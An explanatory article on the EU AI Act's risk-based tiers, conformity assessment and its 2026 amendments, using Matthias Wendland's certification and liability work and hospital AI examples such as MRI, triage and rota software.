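# Matthias Wendland and the Risk-Based Design of the EU AI Act

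## Matthias Wendland, the AI Act and its risk tiers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and is risk-based, meaning that the rules get stricter the more harm a system could do. A few uses of AI are illegal, a longer list of uses must meet detailed requirements, some systems only have to be disclosed as AI, and the rest face almost no rules under the Act. Lawyers often call these groups tiers, and they disagree about whether the Act draws the lines between them in the right places. Matthias Wendland, a German professor of civil law, works on liability for AI, its certification, and how organisations comply with the rules, all of which are close to that dispute.

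### Wendland's career and public record

Wendland studied in Berlin, in Leuven and at the Fletcher School in Massachusetts, took a master's in law at Harvard and worked as a court mediator in Quincy, Massachusetts. He earned a doctorate from Munich in 2015 and the habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in 2016, according to the University of Oldenburg's profile *Prof Dr Matthias Wendland LL.M. (Harvard)*. One thesis dealt with mediation and civil procedure and the other with fairness in standard business terms; neither was about AI. AI law was his main research interest by the time he became professor of Law and Business Innovation at Graz, in Austria. He now holds the chair of Civil Law and the Law of Digital Transformation at Oldenburg, in northern Germany, where he also runs the master's programme in information law and a laboratory that develops working AI systems.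 He is also the university's vice-president for digitalisation, according to its page *Vice-President for Digitalisation*.

The public record of Wendland's views on regulating AI begins with an undated interview that the University of Graz published when he arrived. It probably dates from the spring or summer of 2021, because he looks ahead to a symposium held on 8 October that year. He names liability for medical AI as a central research question and asks whether legal software needs regulation, or even a certification procedure. He does not mention the AI Act, which is not very surprising, since the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal for the Act in April 2021.

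In January 2022, when the proposal was nine months old, Wendland called for intelligent rules that minimise risks and make technological progress possible in a research profile, the University of Graz's *Soll Künstliche Intelligenz entscheiden?* (2022). This is weak evidence that Wendland endorses risk-based regulation, because the statement would fit almost any scheme of regulation and refers to neither the Act nor its tiers. The accompanying article, the University of Graz's *Forscher des Monats*, is about who takes responsibility when algorithms decide, and doesn't discuss the tiers either.

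The symposium papers were published as *Smart Regulation*, edited by Wendland, Eisenberger and Niemann (2023). The book, prompted by the Covid-19 pandemic, is about how far evidence and theory guide policy, and the editors do not mention the Act in their foreword. It includes a chapter on certifying AI that Wendland wrote with Anna Polzer and Stefan Thalmann, though how the chapter relates to the checks in the Act is a separate subject. A second volume, also titled *Smart Regulation* and edited by Niemann, Wendland and Zollner (2024), is about real-time data, and the publisher's summary does not mention the Act.

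Two undated podcasts also come from Wendland's years in Graz. According to the University of Graz, he explains in one of them why AI resembles human intuition more than anything else and how to set normative standards for it. The other, *Should artificial intelligence decide?*, appeared in a series by Arqus, an alliance of European universities. Neither announcement mentions the AI Act.

Of these items, only those from the University of Oldenburg mention the Act by name. Wendland and the lawyer Vera Rüscher teach the university's certificate course *AI law*, in which participants learn which requirements apply to each risk class. Wendland was also due to lecture at the Medical University of Graz on 28 October 2025 on bringing clinical AI into use lawfully. The announcement, on the page of Oldenburg's *Chair of Civil Law and the Law of Digital Transformation*, lists risk classification and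 transparency obligations under the Act among the topics. It comes closer to discussing the tiers than any other item, but it is about meeting the requirements and contains no verdict on whether they apply to the right systems.

Searches in German and English have found no article, commentary or lecture text in which Wendland sets out a full critique of the tiers. The recent publications on the chair's page deal with civil procedure and standard terms. Wendland may well have said more in a podcast or in lectures at Graz. Wendland teaches lawyers how to comply with the risk classes, but neither that teaching nor the written record shows whether Wendland thinks them well drawn, badly drawn or irrelevant. Any assessment of the tiers therefore has to rest largely on other scholars' work.

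### How the Act sorts AI

Most of the Act's duties fall on two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has somebody else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of professional activity. If a software company sells a program for sorting job applications and a bank uses it, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither. As the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*, an organisation that substantially modifies a system or changes its intended purpose may itself become a provider and take on a provider's heavier duties.

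The European Commission's *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the Act's lists, identifies four risk categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk.

The unacceptable-risk tier covers the practices that Article 5 prohibits. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

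A high-risk system is legal only if it meets detailed requirements. A system can fall into this class in two ways. First, it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. Second, it is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The program that sorts job applications is high-risk under Annex III. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks across the system's life, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. Before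 the sale, a conformity assessment checks that the system meets these requirements. The provider or an outside body carries it out, depending on the system.

The third category carries transparency duties under Article 50. For example, users of a customer-service chatbot have to know that they are talking to a machine. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk requirements, so the categories can overlap, although diagrams show them as separate levels of a pyramid. All other systems, such as spam filters, are minimal risk. Their providers can sign up to voluntary codes of conduct, and the general duty concerning staff knowledge of AI applies to them too.

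Risk under the Act combines the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. Parliament and the member states mostly assigned the tiers in advance by listing types of use, rather than requiring a risk assessment of each system. A provider can therefore usually find its system's tier by looking up what the system is for. An important exception is Article 6(3), which lets a provider keep a system used in an Annex III area out of the high-risk class by showing that it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system.

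The Act makes some of its lists easier to update than others. The Commission can add a use to Annex III on its own if the use falls within the eight existing areas and carries at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer carries a high risk, if doing so would not lower the overall level of protection. It cannot add a ninth area this way, and adding a prohibited practice requires full legislation. The Act will therefore take longer to address a new kind of harm outside the eight areas than one inside them.

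General-purpose AI models have separate rules in Chapter V. Such a model can perform many tasks, and companies build it into many products. It becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as an interface. Because the tiers depend largely on a system's purpose, a model with so many uses does not clearly fit any of them. Martin Ebers (2024), in *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence*, goes further and calls the category inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach.

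### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and the proposal's categories did not include general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added them during the negotiations. The lawyer Manuel Mofidian dates the "ChatGPT adjustment" to 11 May 2023 in the lecture slides *Wer haftet, wenn die KI versagt?*.

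A speaker in ZEVEDI's German podcast episode *Digitalgespräch 48* (2024), whose guest is named Wendt, not Wendland, notes that emotion recognition at work also changed tiers, from high-risk to prohibited. In that case, the negotiators bargained over whether a use would be allowed with paperwork or illegal. The negotiations took almost three years. The member states approved the text unanimously in early February 2024, and Parliament passed it shortly before the end of its term. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act was signed on 13 June 2024 and published on 12 July.

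The Act then began to apply in stages. The prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most of the rest, including the requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III, was to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products were to follow a year later.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU delayed the high-risk requirements. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" on AI (in Brussels, an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once). The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 in the resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council of member states followed on 29 June. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days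 before the Annex III requirements were due to apply.

According to its preamble, the delay happened because the technical standards showing providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The Commission had first wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and other aids were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. The legislators chose fixed dates instead.

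| Rules | Start under the 2024 text | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
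| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The digital omnibus kept the AI Act's four risk categories and the eight areas of Annex III, but it moved some of the categories' boundaries. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, describes the amendments as keeping the risk-based approach and mainly adjusting deadlines, which is right about the structure but not about the boundaries.

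In the top risk tier, the two new bans extend Article 5 to "nudification" apps and to systems that generate child sexual abuse material. They also apply to providers who did not intend such output but failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

Most of the changes to the high-risk class reduce obligations. The definition of a safety component now limits safety functions to those meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts. It is unclear how much this narrows the class, because a component whose failure would endanger people still counts, whatever its maker built it for. A bigger change is that the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products,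 the Commission can limit particular requirements where the law on that product already protects people at least as well. Providers who use the Article 6(3) exception must still register, but with less information.

Chatbot providers must still make clear that the chatbot is a machine. The general duty on staff knowledge, which applies even to minimal-risk systems, is now slightly weaker. Providers and deployers have to support their employees' understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. The main change for general-purpose models is that the AI Office, part of the Commission, now has sole charge of supervising most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

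In December 2026, the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply. The high-risk requirements, the most elaborate part of the Act, do not yet apply, so critics can so far judge them only as written. Some systems will remain exempt even after the requirements take effect. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

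## Certification of AI systems: Wendland's work and the Act's own checks

Certification usually means that an independent body examines a product against published criteria and confirms that it meets them. The AI Act's conformity assessment is often weaker, because the providers of most Annex III systems examine their own products. Wendland worked on certification in Graz and still does in Oldenburg, so Wendland's opinion of the Act's checks would be especially useful, but the public record covers only the subject of that work.

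### Certification research in Graz and Oldenburg

The chapter by Polzer, Thalmann and Wendland, "Zertifizierung Künstlicher Intelligenz" ("Certification of artificial intelligence"), runs to about sixteen pages in the 2023 volume. It is in the part on corporate governance and is followed by Florian Möslein's response about AI in the governing bodies of stock corporations. The volume became free to read in March 2023, according to the University of Vienna. That was more than a year before the Act's final text, so the three authors could only have commented on a draft. The abstract of the volume by Wendland and colleagues describes the goal as regulation that is both efficient and guided by ethical values, but it covers the whole book and contains no position on certification.

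Thalmann, who headed the university's centre for business analytics and data science, described the problem in more detail elsewhere. Those statements are Thalmann's own and may not reflect the three authors' joint conclusions.

Thalmann's group and the healthcare company Fresenius Kabi Austria studied an AI system that checks medicines during production and decides which to discard. Software for such sensitive tasks needs certification, but the University of Graz reported that no approach to certifying AI existed apart from the EU's draft. The system had learned its rules from past decisions by human inspectors, and nobody knew what those rules were. The researchers added components that explain the system's output and tested it on artificial special cases. According to the university, this made the models understandable, and the group became the university's first to certify AI in a pharmaceutical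 setting. The announcement doesn't mention an outside certifier, so "certify" probably means that the researchers themselves showed that the system met the requirements.

Thalmann said the project shows how to put the EU's proposal into practice. That may be true of the method, but the Act probably doesn't class this system as high-risk. Neither the product laws in Annex I nor the uses in Annex III cover the manufacture of medicines, which has its own EU rules. An AI system whose mistakes could kill patients may therefore need no conformity assessment under the Act. Whether this is a flaw in the Act's risk tiers depends on how well pharmaceutical law controls such systems.

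Thalmann's centre also joined a wider certification initiative in Graz, covered in the October issue of the magazine New Business (2021). The other partners included the testing company SGS, Graz University of Technology and the research centre Know Center, which promised a "360°" view of data, algorithms, cybersecurity, processes, ethics and law. SGS wanted accredited third parties to carry out the assessments, though it sells certification and so has a commercial interest in that approach. The university's rector, Harald Kainz, argued that one-off testing can't show that an AI system will withstand cyberattacks, and that evidence must be gathered continuously. Thalmann called the lack of auditing procedures a major barrier to the adoption of AI. The announcement also included a warning that the EU's planned law could overburden companies.

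According to the University of Oldenburg, Wendland is now developing a "360-degree certification procedure" for AI systems with international partners. Judging by its label, the procedure may be linked to the Graz initiative, which began while Wendland worked there. This is only a guess, because the Graz announcement does not mention Wendland and the Oldenburg profile does not mention the initiative.

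The profile gives no criteria for the certificates and does not identify who would issue them. The project focuses on the lawful and secure use of automated decision-making in public administration and companies, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and AI that supports human decisions. This is broader than the Act's conformity assessment, which covers only high-risk systems and not, for example, ChatGPT used to draft office letters. The Act also makes the provider responsible for the assessment before sale, whereas much of the Oldenburg project seems to concern what deployers do afterwards. The project's broader scope is only weak evidence that Wendland finds the high-risk class too narrow, since organisations may want a certificate for other reasons, such as liability or data protection.

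### How a system passes the Act's check

For example, the software company has to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 before selling the program for sorting job applications. Article 8 contains the general duty to comply, and Articles 9 to 15 contain the specific requirements.

| Article | The provider's duty | Example for the recruitment program |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level | Find out whether the program marks down older applicants |
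| 10 | Use suitable and representative data, and look for bias | Check whether the past hiring decisions in the training data were biased |
| 11 and 12 | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Record how the company tested the program, and log its rankings |
| 13 | Give deployers the information they need to interpret the output | Explain to the bank what a score means and when it is unreliable |
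| 14 | Make effective human oversight possible | Let a recruiter overrule a ranking |
| 15 | Ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Make sure that hidden text in a CV can't manipulate the score |

The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written internal procedures for meeting these requirements. The legal scholars Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union’s AI Act*, regard the quality and risk management systems as the centrepiece of the Act. They point out that most of the other requirements concern whether software performs reliably and as its provider claims. Reliable performance helps protect people, but a program can perform reliably and still cause harm.

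Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" are imprecise, and the legislators meant technical standards to supply the detail. The Act follows the approach EU product law has used since 1985, in which legislation contains only essential requirements and European standards bodies write the specifications. In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, providers who follow the standard get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that their systems meet the requirements it covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers may ignore the standards and interpret the articles themselves, but they must then defend their interpretation. If no suitable standards appear, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

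Late standards were one reason for the delay to the high-risk requirements. CEN and CENELEC may have finished some standards since July 2026, but the presumption of conformity starts only when the Commission publishes a standard's reference. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have to comply without them, unless the legislators grant another delay.

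The software company must next carry out a conformity assessment under Article 43, using a procedure called internal control, which involves no outsider. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring the program match the documentation. Article 43 of the 2024 text prescribes internal control for seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment. Smuha and Yeung therefore give the Act too much credit when they write that providers of Annex III systems can instead choose a notified body, a private certifier that a national authority has approved for the task. The company could buy a private certificate to reassure customers, but it would still have to do its own assessment.

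Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers need a notified body if they have not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, or if none exist. Providers that have fully applied them can choose to assess their systems themselves. Until the delayed standards arrive, more biometric systems will need an outside check than afterwards. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, mostly follows the assessment procedure in the law on those products.

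Finally, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, enters the program in an EU database and can then sell it across the Union. The CE mark on a recruitment program therefore shows only that the provider has declared its own product compliant. After the sale, the provider has to monitor how the program performs and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after the sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

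### What the Act leaves open for certifiers

In an earlier white paper, the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme asked when AI systems should need certification, which criteria should apply and what infrastructure would make certification efficient. The Act settles the first question with its high-risk class but leaves much of the detail on criteria to the standards.

The Act creates a legal procedure for checking AI, which fills the gap Thalmann described in the drug project, at least on paper. It only partly addresses the black-box problem. Article 13 requires that deployers get enough information to interpret the output, but the provider doesn't have to work out which rules the system has learned. Explanation components like those in the drug project are one way to comply. The Act also partly meets Kainz's demand for continuous evidence, because it requires logs and monitoring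 but leaves both mainly to the provider and the deployer. It largely doesn't follow SGS's preference for accredited third parties, at least for Annex III.

Certifiers also need to know which tests to run. *AI Assessment in Practice*, which presents a certification scheme, found that neither legal requirements nor technical standards give clear instructions on methods and metrics. The project behind it identified 95 technical methods for assessing properties such as robustness and explainability, and linked them to the Act's requirements. Testers who choose different methods from this list may reach different verdicts on the same system. Four years after the initiative began, Autischer, Kowald and Waxnegger (2025), researchers at the Know Center and the technical university in Graz, wrote in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* that there was still no complete and practical certification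 process.

### Smuha and Yeung's objection

Smuha and Yeung argue that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to the companies it is supposed to regulate. Under Article 9, the provider identifies the risks and also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although other people bear it. For example, a software company might accept a program that wrongly rejects a few more applicants with foreign names, though those applicants would probably find that risk unacceptable.

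Smuha and Yeung also find Article 9(3) ambiguous. It limits the relevant risks to those that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider could read this as permission to ignore any other risk. They think the Act's purpose supports a different reading, on which a system with an unacceptable risk of that kind can't be put on the market. The courts may have to decide which reading is right.

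Public authorities mostly act after the sale. Annex III systems need no licence, unlike medicines, and face no routine inspection. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, evaluates a system when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If a provider falsely claims to have followed a standard, the claim may go unnoticed until the authority evaluates the system.

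Smuha and Yeung support their case with a 2018 study by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan, who found that toy recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent verification. This is weak evidence about AI. A recall means someone caught a bad toy, so frequent recalls may partly reflect better enforcement, and testing a toy for loose parts is much easier than testing a recruitment program for discrimination.

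The PIP breast implant scandal is stronger evidence, but it also counts against outside certifiers. The manufacturer used industrial silicone, and about 40,000 women in France received the implants. A reputable German notified body had certified them after auditing the manufacturer's quality management. The procedure did not require it to inspect the implants themselves. Notified bodies under the AI Act also examine quality management and documents. Their procedure is somewhat stricter, since they are supposed to run their own tests if the provider's do not satisfy them. Still, sending every recruitment program to a notified body would achieve little if that body only read the documents.

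A defender of the Act can reply that the provider knows its system better than any inspector does, and that standards will limit its discretion. If a standard prescribes a test for bias, a provider that wants the presumption of conformity can't substitute an easier one. Surveillance authorities can demand documentation, training data and, in exceptional cases, source code, and they can order a recall. People can complain to these authorities, and many people affected by a decision can demand an explanation from the deployer. Smuha and Yeung also objected that standards are available only for a fee, but this objection is now much weaker. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have free access to harmonised standards because they are part of EU law.

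This reply is fairly convincing for accuracy and cybersecurity, where engineers can agree on measurements, but much less so for fundamental rights. CENELEC's rules call for objectively verifiable requirements and test methods. A standard could require the software company to compare how often its program rejects men and women, but whether a given difference is unlawful depends on the job, the reasons for the difference and the case law. Smuha and Yeung doubt that any general metric can capture this. They add that standards committees are made up mostly of engineers and computer scientists, often from large companies, who rarely have expertise in human rights. Both scholars were involved in the EU expert group that drew up voluntary ethics guidelines for AI. When the group piloted its assessment list, most respondents were baffled by the idea of considering their system's effect on fundamental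 rights.

The national market surveillance authorities were late too, so neither of the safeguards in the defender's reply was ready on time. Even a well-staffed authority would depend heavily on complaints and incident reports. The bank has to tell applicants that it uses the program, but a single rejected applicant can't see a pattern across thousands of decisions, and the provider and the bank hold the data that could reveal one.

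## AI in a hospital: how the high-risk class is drawn

Hospital software can be classed as high-risk through the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), one of the product laws in Annex I, or through the list of uses in Annex III. Plenty of hospital software qualifies through neither route. Three tools illustrate the differences: a program that reads MRI scans, a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and a program that plans staff rotas.

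The most detailed guidance on classifying these systems is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. It predates the July amendments and isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Every classification starts from the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, rather than any use a doctor later finds for it.

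### Software that reads MRI scans

Suppose a company sells a program that marks possible tumours on MRI scans. The program is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it falls under one of the Annex I laws and that law requires an outside check.

The program falls under the MDR, whose definition of a medical device includes software that the manufacturer intends for diagnosis. Because the company sells the program separately and for a purpose of its own, the program is itself the product, and there is no need to ask whether it is a safety component.

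Whether the tumour program needs an outside check depends on its class under the MDR. The classes are I, IIa, IIb and III, and from class IIa upwards a notified body must carry out the check. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The tumour program therefore needs a notified body whichever of these classes it belongs to, and it is high-risk under the AI Act. The exemption in Article 6(3) doesn't apply, because it covers only Annex III uses.

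Nobody has assessed the program's risk under the AI Act during this procedure. As the European Commission explains, the Act builds on the risk classes in product law and doesn't change them. If legislators moved such programs to class I of the MDR, the programs would normally leave the Act's high-risk class too.

The definition of a safety component matters more for AI inside the scanner. AI that stops a scan when the patient's tissue gets too warm is a safety component, while AI that only schedules appointments efficiently is not. AI that speeds up scans by filling in missing image data is a harder case. Its purpose is efficiency, but it would probably still count as one because an error could remove a tumour from the image.

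### Emergency triage software

Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems by name, in the area of essential services. A program that ranks the people in a waiting room by urgency is therefore high-risk unless its provider can use the Article 6(3) exemption. The provider would have to show that the system poses no significant risk of harm and does at least one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
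- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a human properly reviews them.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that performs profiling can never use the exemption. Profiling, a term from data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, behaviour or performance at work. Triage software does this with a patient's age, symptoms and blood pressure, so its provider almost certainly can't use the exemption. Having a nurse confirm every ranking doesn't change this. In the European Commission's interpretation, human involvement can help show that a system's task is only procedural or preparatory, but requiring it isn't enough on its own to take a system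 out of the high-risk class.

A program that only turns ambulance crews' notes into a standard form is more likely to be exempt. However, if its output feeds the ranking program and the two together influence who is treated first, they count as a single high-risk system under the Commission's draft.

Triage software may also be a medical device. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems under the AI Act* quotes a passage from the draft guidelines on this double classification. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the draft adds a possible third ground by placing AI that infers a patient's health from signals such as an ECG in the biometrics area of Annex III.

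The double classification determines who checks the software. Since July, the provider of a system that falls under both annexes has had to follow the procedure in the product law, according to the amended Article 43 on EUR-Lex. A notified body will therefore examine triage software that is a medical device of class IIa or above. If the software isn't a medical device, only the provider examines it, although patients face much the same danger.

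### The staff rota planner

A rota planner isn't a medical device, so only the employment area of Annex III matters. This area covers AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal, that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates workers. Whether a planner is high-risk depends on which data it uses and what it does with them.

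| Function of the planner | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Fill shifts using expected patient numbers, legal rest periods and required qualifications | Not high-risk, unless a rota counts as a decision on the terms of work |
| Check a finished rota for breaches of the rest periods | Not high-risk, or exempt |
| Assign night shifts using predictions of which nurses will call in sick | High-risk, with no exemption because of profiling |
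| Compare how fast nurses work and report the slowest to a manager | High-risk, with no exemption because of profiling |

The first row is the least certain. A rota determines when people work and sometimes how much overtime pay they get, so a broad reading of "terms" could cover every automatic planner. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the Commission reads the employment category broadly. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says the classification depends mainly on whether the system materially influences employment decisions, even if a manager formally takes them. But a planner that only applies rules written by the hospital may not be AI at all, since the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output.

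According to the European Commission, a provider that advertises its planner as a way to identify unreliable nurses can't keep it out of the high-risk class by excluding that use in the terms of service. If a hospital buys an ordinary planner and starts using it to rate its nurses, the hospital can take on a provider's duties.

None of these facts concerns patients, so an ordinary planner could leave an intensive care unit dangerously short of nurses at night and still not be high-risk.

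### When the software harms a patient

An injured patient can't claim compensation under the AI Act. Compensation depends on liability law, the subject on which Wendland's views are best documented. The Act does include a right to an explanation of a decision, but it covers only Annex III systems, so a patient could ask the hospital to explain a triage ranking but not a missed tumour.

In the interview with the University of Graz, Wendland argues that AI systems differ from earlier technology because they develop their own models, keep learning and adapt their behaviour, so nobody can predict or verify how they will behave. They are also black boxes, which in his view makes it practically impossible to prove fault or trace causes. He mentions explainable AI as a preventive approach and gives the example of software that marks the areas of an MRI image that mattered most for a diagnosis.

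The argument is convincing about a developer's fault, because a patient can hardly show which design decision was careless. It is less convincing about causation, because an expert can rerun the program and compare the result with a radiologist's reading if the hospital has kept the scan and the same version of the program. Not all medical AI systems adapt after the sale, since manufacturers can freeze the model beforehand. Marking the parts of the image that mattered to the result would help a radiologist notice some errors, but it wouldn't show why those parts mattered.

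The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, removes part of the obstacle. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Like its 1985 predecessor, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It also expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective.

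The largest change for Wendland's problem concerns proof. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or its causal link to the injury is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

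The high-risk class will also affect compensation claims. Courts presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's requirements apply, a patient could argue that the company trained its MRI program on unsuitable data in breach of Article 10. A patient harmed by understaffing can't use this argument against the maker of an ordinary rota planner, because the planner doesn't have to meet those requirements.

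The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or a nurse's lost overtime pay. It targets manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A patient who blames the hospital, for example because a radiologist trusted the program blindly, generally has to prove fault under national law. German law makes this easier in some medical cases, such as after a gross error in treatment.

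The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help claimants in fault-based cases. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, it would also have required them to presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output or its failure to produce one. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The difficulty Wendland described therefore remains largely a matter for national law when the defendant is a hospital.

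### Two laws for one device

The company behind the MRI program has to comply with both the MDR and the AI Act. Wendland's October 2025 lecture, "Beyond the Sandbox: Regulatory Readiness for Clinical AI Applications", covered this combination. According to the University of Oldenburg's announcement, the topics also included data quality and the continuous operation of AI systems in clinics, and the goal was a practical regulatory strategy that enables innovation and creates trust. The announcement contains no criticism or defence of double regulation.

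The legal scholar Martin Ebers criticizes the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) for defining terms such as "importer" and "putting into service" differently and for not settling which law prevails in a conflict. The two laws may also treat opaque software differently. Some opaque neural networks are more accurate than programs whose reasoning people can follow. The MDR allows a manufacturer to accept a risk that the benefits outweigh, so a very accurate but opaque MRI program could pass. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off. It probably does to some extent, because Article 13 only requires a system to be "sufficiently" transparent, and Ebers acknowledges that this wording is flexible.

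For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) consulted people who have to comply, through 15 semi-structured interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They deliberately chose a varied group of companies and civil society organisations, from sectors including healthcare, banking and car manufacturing. Two researchers then coded the transcripts, grouping statements into themes that emerged from the material.

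Healthcare companies reported a lot of duplication. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the software company Tiplu, said the Act spells out much of what the MDR already implies, for example on data quality and bias, and that only human oversight is really new. Soeder wanted the notified body to add the Act's requirements to its existing checklist. Julia Hoxha, who runs Zana Technologies, warned that notified bodies are already overworked and would have to review the same device twice. Another complaint was that the Act seemed to require a CE mark before the clinical evaluation, whereas the MDR requires clinical evidence before a device gets the mark. Outside healthcare, the bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment and one part of German banking rules overlap by about 90 percent.

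The study is good evidence of which problems companies see, but it can't show how common or expensive they are. The sample was small and not random, the 90 percent figure is one bank's estimate, and no one yet had to comply with the high-risk requirements. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks, which may have influenced who took part.

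The July amendments address several of these complaints. Notified bodies for medical devices can also check the Act's requirements under certain conditions, but must apply for a separate designation by 28 January 2028. Providers of AI in medical devices can use the Act's rules for testing in real-world conditions, which should ease the conflict over clinical evidence. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit for products such as medical devices.

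The legislators exempted machinery but not medical devices. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. The association had wanted a single route through the device laws, and it may still get one. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making those laws the primary framework for AI in medical devices. In *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expects the revision of the device laws to become the main forum for this dispute.

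### Fixed lists or case-by-case assessment

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that the Act isn't truly risk-based, partly because it relies on a predefined list of high-risk uses. The list overregulates harmless tools in Annex III areas, such as software that finds duplicates in a dataset, because the provider has to make the case for an exemption. It also underregulates other tools. Ebers gives the example of healthcare software that isn't a medical device but can still harm patients, and the rota planner raises the same problem.

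Ebers also objects to the weak evidence behind the Act's categories and to its lack of a separate test of whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. The Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations that used closed questions and suggested answers. Parliament and the member states then added categories with little or no justification. Ebers calls the result a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". That charge is fairer for parts of Annex III than for the MRI program, whose class comes from the MDR and depends on how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient.

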